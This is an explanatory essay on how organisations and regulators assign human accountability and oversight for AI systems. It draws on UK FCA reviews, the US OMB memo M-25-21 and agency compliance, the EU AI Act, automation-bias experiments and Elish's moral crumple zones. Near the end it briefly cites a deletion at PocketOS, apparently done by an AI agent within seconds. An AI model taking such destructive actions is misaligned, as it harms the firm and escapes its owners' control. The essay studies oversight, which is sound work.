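The steps a manager must take to control an AI system are still unclear. In January 2026 a committee of MPs asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year how well senior managers need to understand the AI they oversee, as Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026) reports. The FCA's Mills Review of AI in retail finance, published in July, found that the regime works while people make the decisions with help from AI, but comes under strain when they only approve or observe what the AI does, according to TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*. The model may be hard to understand, and its behaviour may drift after the manager approves it. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026) notes the review's interest in clearer guidance on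 reasonable steps.

The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October, gives examples of good and poor practice, drawn partly from the regulator's live testing of firms' AI. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complained that the examples revealed little about what the regulator expects (Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026)). In November the FCA reminded firms that use AI agents that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers (Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026)). A bank therefore can't excuse a breach by blaming the agent, but its managers still need to know how much testing is enough.

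### High-impact AI in US agencies

The US government regulates its own use of AI through memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued on 3 April 2025. Under the memorandum, an AI use is *high-impact* if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. This would normally include a system that decides who gets a benefit, but not one that tidies up meeting notes.

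OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* requires agencies to apply minimum practices to high-impact uses of AI. They must test the system before deployment, assess its likely effects, monitor it for harm once it is in use, train the people who use it and build in a fail-safe. They must also let people appeal decisions that affect them and let users give feedback. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system.

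Each agency's chief AI officer decides on exceptions. The officer may exempt a small, short pilot if participation is voluntary where practicable. This makes it easier to learn from a limited trial, but the first people to encounter an untested system lose the guaranteed protections. The officer may also waive a practice for a particular system, for example if the practice would seriously impede a critical operation. The agency must report the waiver to OMB and disclose it publicly.

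The same official also has the job of promoting AI. MeriTalk reports that a government fact sheet on the memorandum describes chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates". A bank's validator, by contrast, is supposed to have no stake in a model's approval. The Office of Personnel Management, which manages federal staffing, involves more people in the decision. A board chaired by the agency's director considers waiver requests and approves each move to a new phase of development (OPM's *AI Compliance Plan*).

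### After the April 2026 deadline

FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what 28 agencies had done soon after the 3 April 2026 deadline. Most of the evidence comes from the agencies' own inventories of their AI uses.

| Agency | What its statements or inventory showed |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 90 deployed high-impact uses with all compliance fields filled in, and four others retired or moved back to development |
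| Labor | One high-impact use, reported as compliant |
| NASA | One high-impact use, with monitoring rules unfinished and no completed independent review |
| State | One high-impact use retired, and no information on appeals for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | One use reclassified as not high-impact, and another not yet compliant |
| Energy | Two deployed uses reclassified as not high-impact |
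| Homeland Security, Justice, Health, Commerce, Transportation | No updated inventory |

The deadline had some effect. Veterans Affairs pulled back four systems, and Labor said it had paused or ended any use that fell short. But the inventories are compliance records, and a reader can't tell from them whether the tests were any good, even though Veterans Affairs completed nine fields for each of 90 uses. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory listed two of them as unfinished. Outside auditors would have to examine the systems to settle such discrepancies.

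Reclassifying a system as not high-impact removes the requirements altogether. The reclassification may be correct. The Energy Department's two systems were versions of Microsoft's Copilot, and a general office assistant is often not the principal basis for any decision. But reclassifying is also an easy way to meet a deadline, so an auditor should check what staff use the system for. FedScoop found only one waiver in use, which waived independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The tool did not need a waiver, because the Energy Department had classed it as not high-impact.

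The missing inventories matter more than any of these. Homeland Security agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and check their identity against a database. The department had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days, which may explain part of the delay, though agencies had been preparing for similar rules since March 2024.

### The EU's duty to assign oversight

Under the EU's AI Act, an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system must assign people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support to oversee it. The system's maker must design it so that these people can understand its limits, guard against automation bias, override its output and stop it. The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers have agreed to postpone it until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until August 2028 for AI built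 into regulated products.

| Rule | Person or office named | Who bears the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| US bank guidance, 2026 version | People with defined roles, such as a model's owner | Nobody, under the guidance itself |
| UK Senior Managers Regime | The senior manager for that part of the business | The manager, as well as the firm |
| M-25-21 | The agency's chief AI officer | Nobody personally, but the agency must stop using the system |
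| EU AI Act | The people who oversee the system in use | The organisation, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

The EU's overseer may be someone who reviews individual cases and has no say in whether the deployment continues. The British manager controls a whole department but may never see an AI output. The EU rule is better in that it requires the organisation to give the overseer the means to do the job.

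### Experiments on accountability

Accountability could help most where people rely too heavily on a machine. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights, half of them with an automated aid that told them when to act. The aid gave no prompt for six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, while those without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although they knew that the instruments contradicting it were always accurate. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

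Skitka, Mosier and Burdick then tested a remedy in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). They told some students that they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These students missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions than students who had to answer for other parts of the task or for nothing. A bank therefore should not expect a model's owner to catch more errors if it judges the owner on costs saved.

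*Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reports a similar test on airline pilots, in which telling them they were accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors. But the researchers noticed this only afterwards, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable in the first place. The law already holds pilots responsible for their aircraft, so one more reminder may add little, and senior bankers are in much the same position.

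Later studies are small. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports an experiment in which 52 students identified targets with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, unless they were held accountable. Each of the four combinations of reliability and accountability had only about 13 students.

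The earlier experiments also had a researcher in the room, unlike most workplaces. In *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) told 20 people that they would be interviewed after a computer game and another 20 that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed significantly on three of 11 measures, all of them game scores. People who expected an interview did not rate themselves as significantly better prepared to justify their decisions. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because few employees believe that nobody records their work.

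Wilkins found only two earlier published experiments on accountability and automation, and no evidence on how long the effect lasts. Most experiments were short, but a model's owner may hold the job for years. Wilkins also cites a review which found that accountability works best when people learn of it before they decide and don't know what their audience wants to hear. A senior manager can usually guess what the regulator wants to hear, and may produce more paperwork instead of thinking harder.

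### Elish's objection

A named person can also take the blame for a system they could not control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. Here, though, blaming the nearest human operator protects the technology's reputation.

Elish's main examples are the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people. Newspapers blamed the operators and the pilots, who had made serious mistakes. But the plant's control room had no direct gauge of a critical water level, and managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. On Flight 447, ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving control to pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring automation. They had four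 minutes and 20 seconds to recover the plane. The stall warning stopped when the plane's angle became extreme, then sounded again each time a pilot began to correct it.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had misidentified her, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. Within days the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors later cleared Uber of criminal liability. The driver, who had been streaming a television show, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame, but Uber had assigned one person to watch a car that rarely needed help, and people do that task badly.

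In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the public blamed the computer rather than the operators. Elish points out that the operators could not have known about the fault, and that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, after investigators had traced them to the manufacturer. Organisations could likewise finish an investigation before they name a culprit.

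The objection is strongest against rules that make a low-level reviewer answerable. The UK regime largely avoids it by naming people who control budgets, hire staff and can refuse a supplier's product, and by excusing those who took reasonable steps. The regulator faulted Abarca for not seeking assurances when he could have, regardless of what caused the computer failure. Utah went too far the other way by protecting the physician named on an AI renewal, who therefore has less reason to check it.

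### What an owner needs

A fair test of naming a responsible person is whether that person could have prevented the harm. Suppose a bank's AI system decides 1,000 loan applications a day, and an update makes it reject creditworthy applicants. If the system's owner gets a monthly report, the fault could affect 30,000 people before the owner learns of it. A daily alert would cut that to about 1,000, but only if the owner can stop the system the same day. If stopping it requires a vote by a committee that meets quarterly, the fault could affect 90,000 people. A committee can sensibly decide whether to widen a system's use, because delaying that decision harms few people, but one person on duty should be able to pause the system.

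The owner also needs to know about things that staff and suppliers may prefer not to mention, such as overruled warnings or changes to the underlying model. If a supplier won't disclose its updates, the owner is answerable for a system that the supplier can change without telling them. The owner can insist on notice in the contract or refuse to buy, but only before the bank depends on the product.

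Giving owners enough time is harder. If the chief AI officer at Veterans Affairs spent half a day a month on each of the department's 90 deployed high-impact uses, that would take 45 working days a month. That official can set rules and grant waivers but can't know how each system is behaving, so each system needs its own owner. When harm happens within seconds, as in the deletion at PocketOS, no owner can intervene in time, so it is fairer to judge owners on the access they allowed beforehand.

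An organisation can check all this with a drill. It introduces a harmless fault into a test copy of the system, sends the resulting alerts through the normal channels, and times how long the owner takes to learn of the fault and order a stop. If the owner never learns of it, or nobody carries out the order, the organisation has made the owner accountable for the system without giving them control over it.
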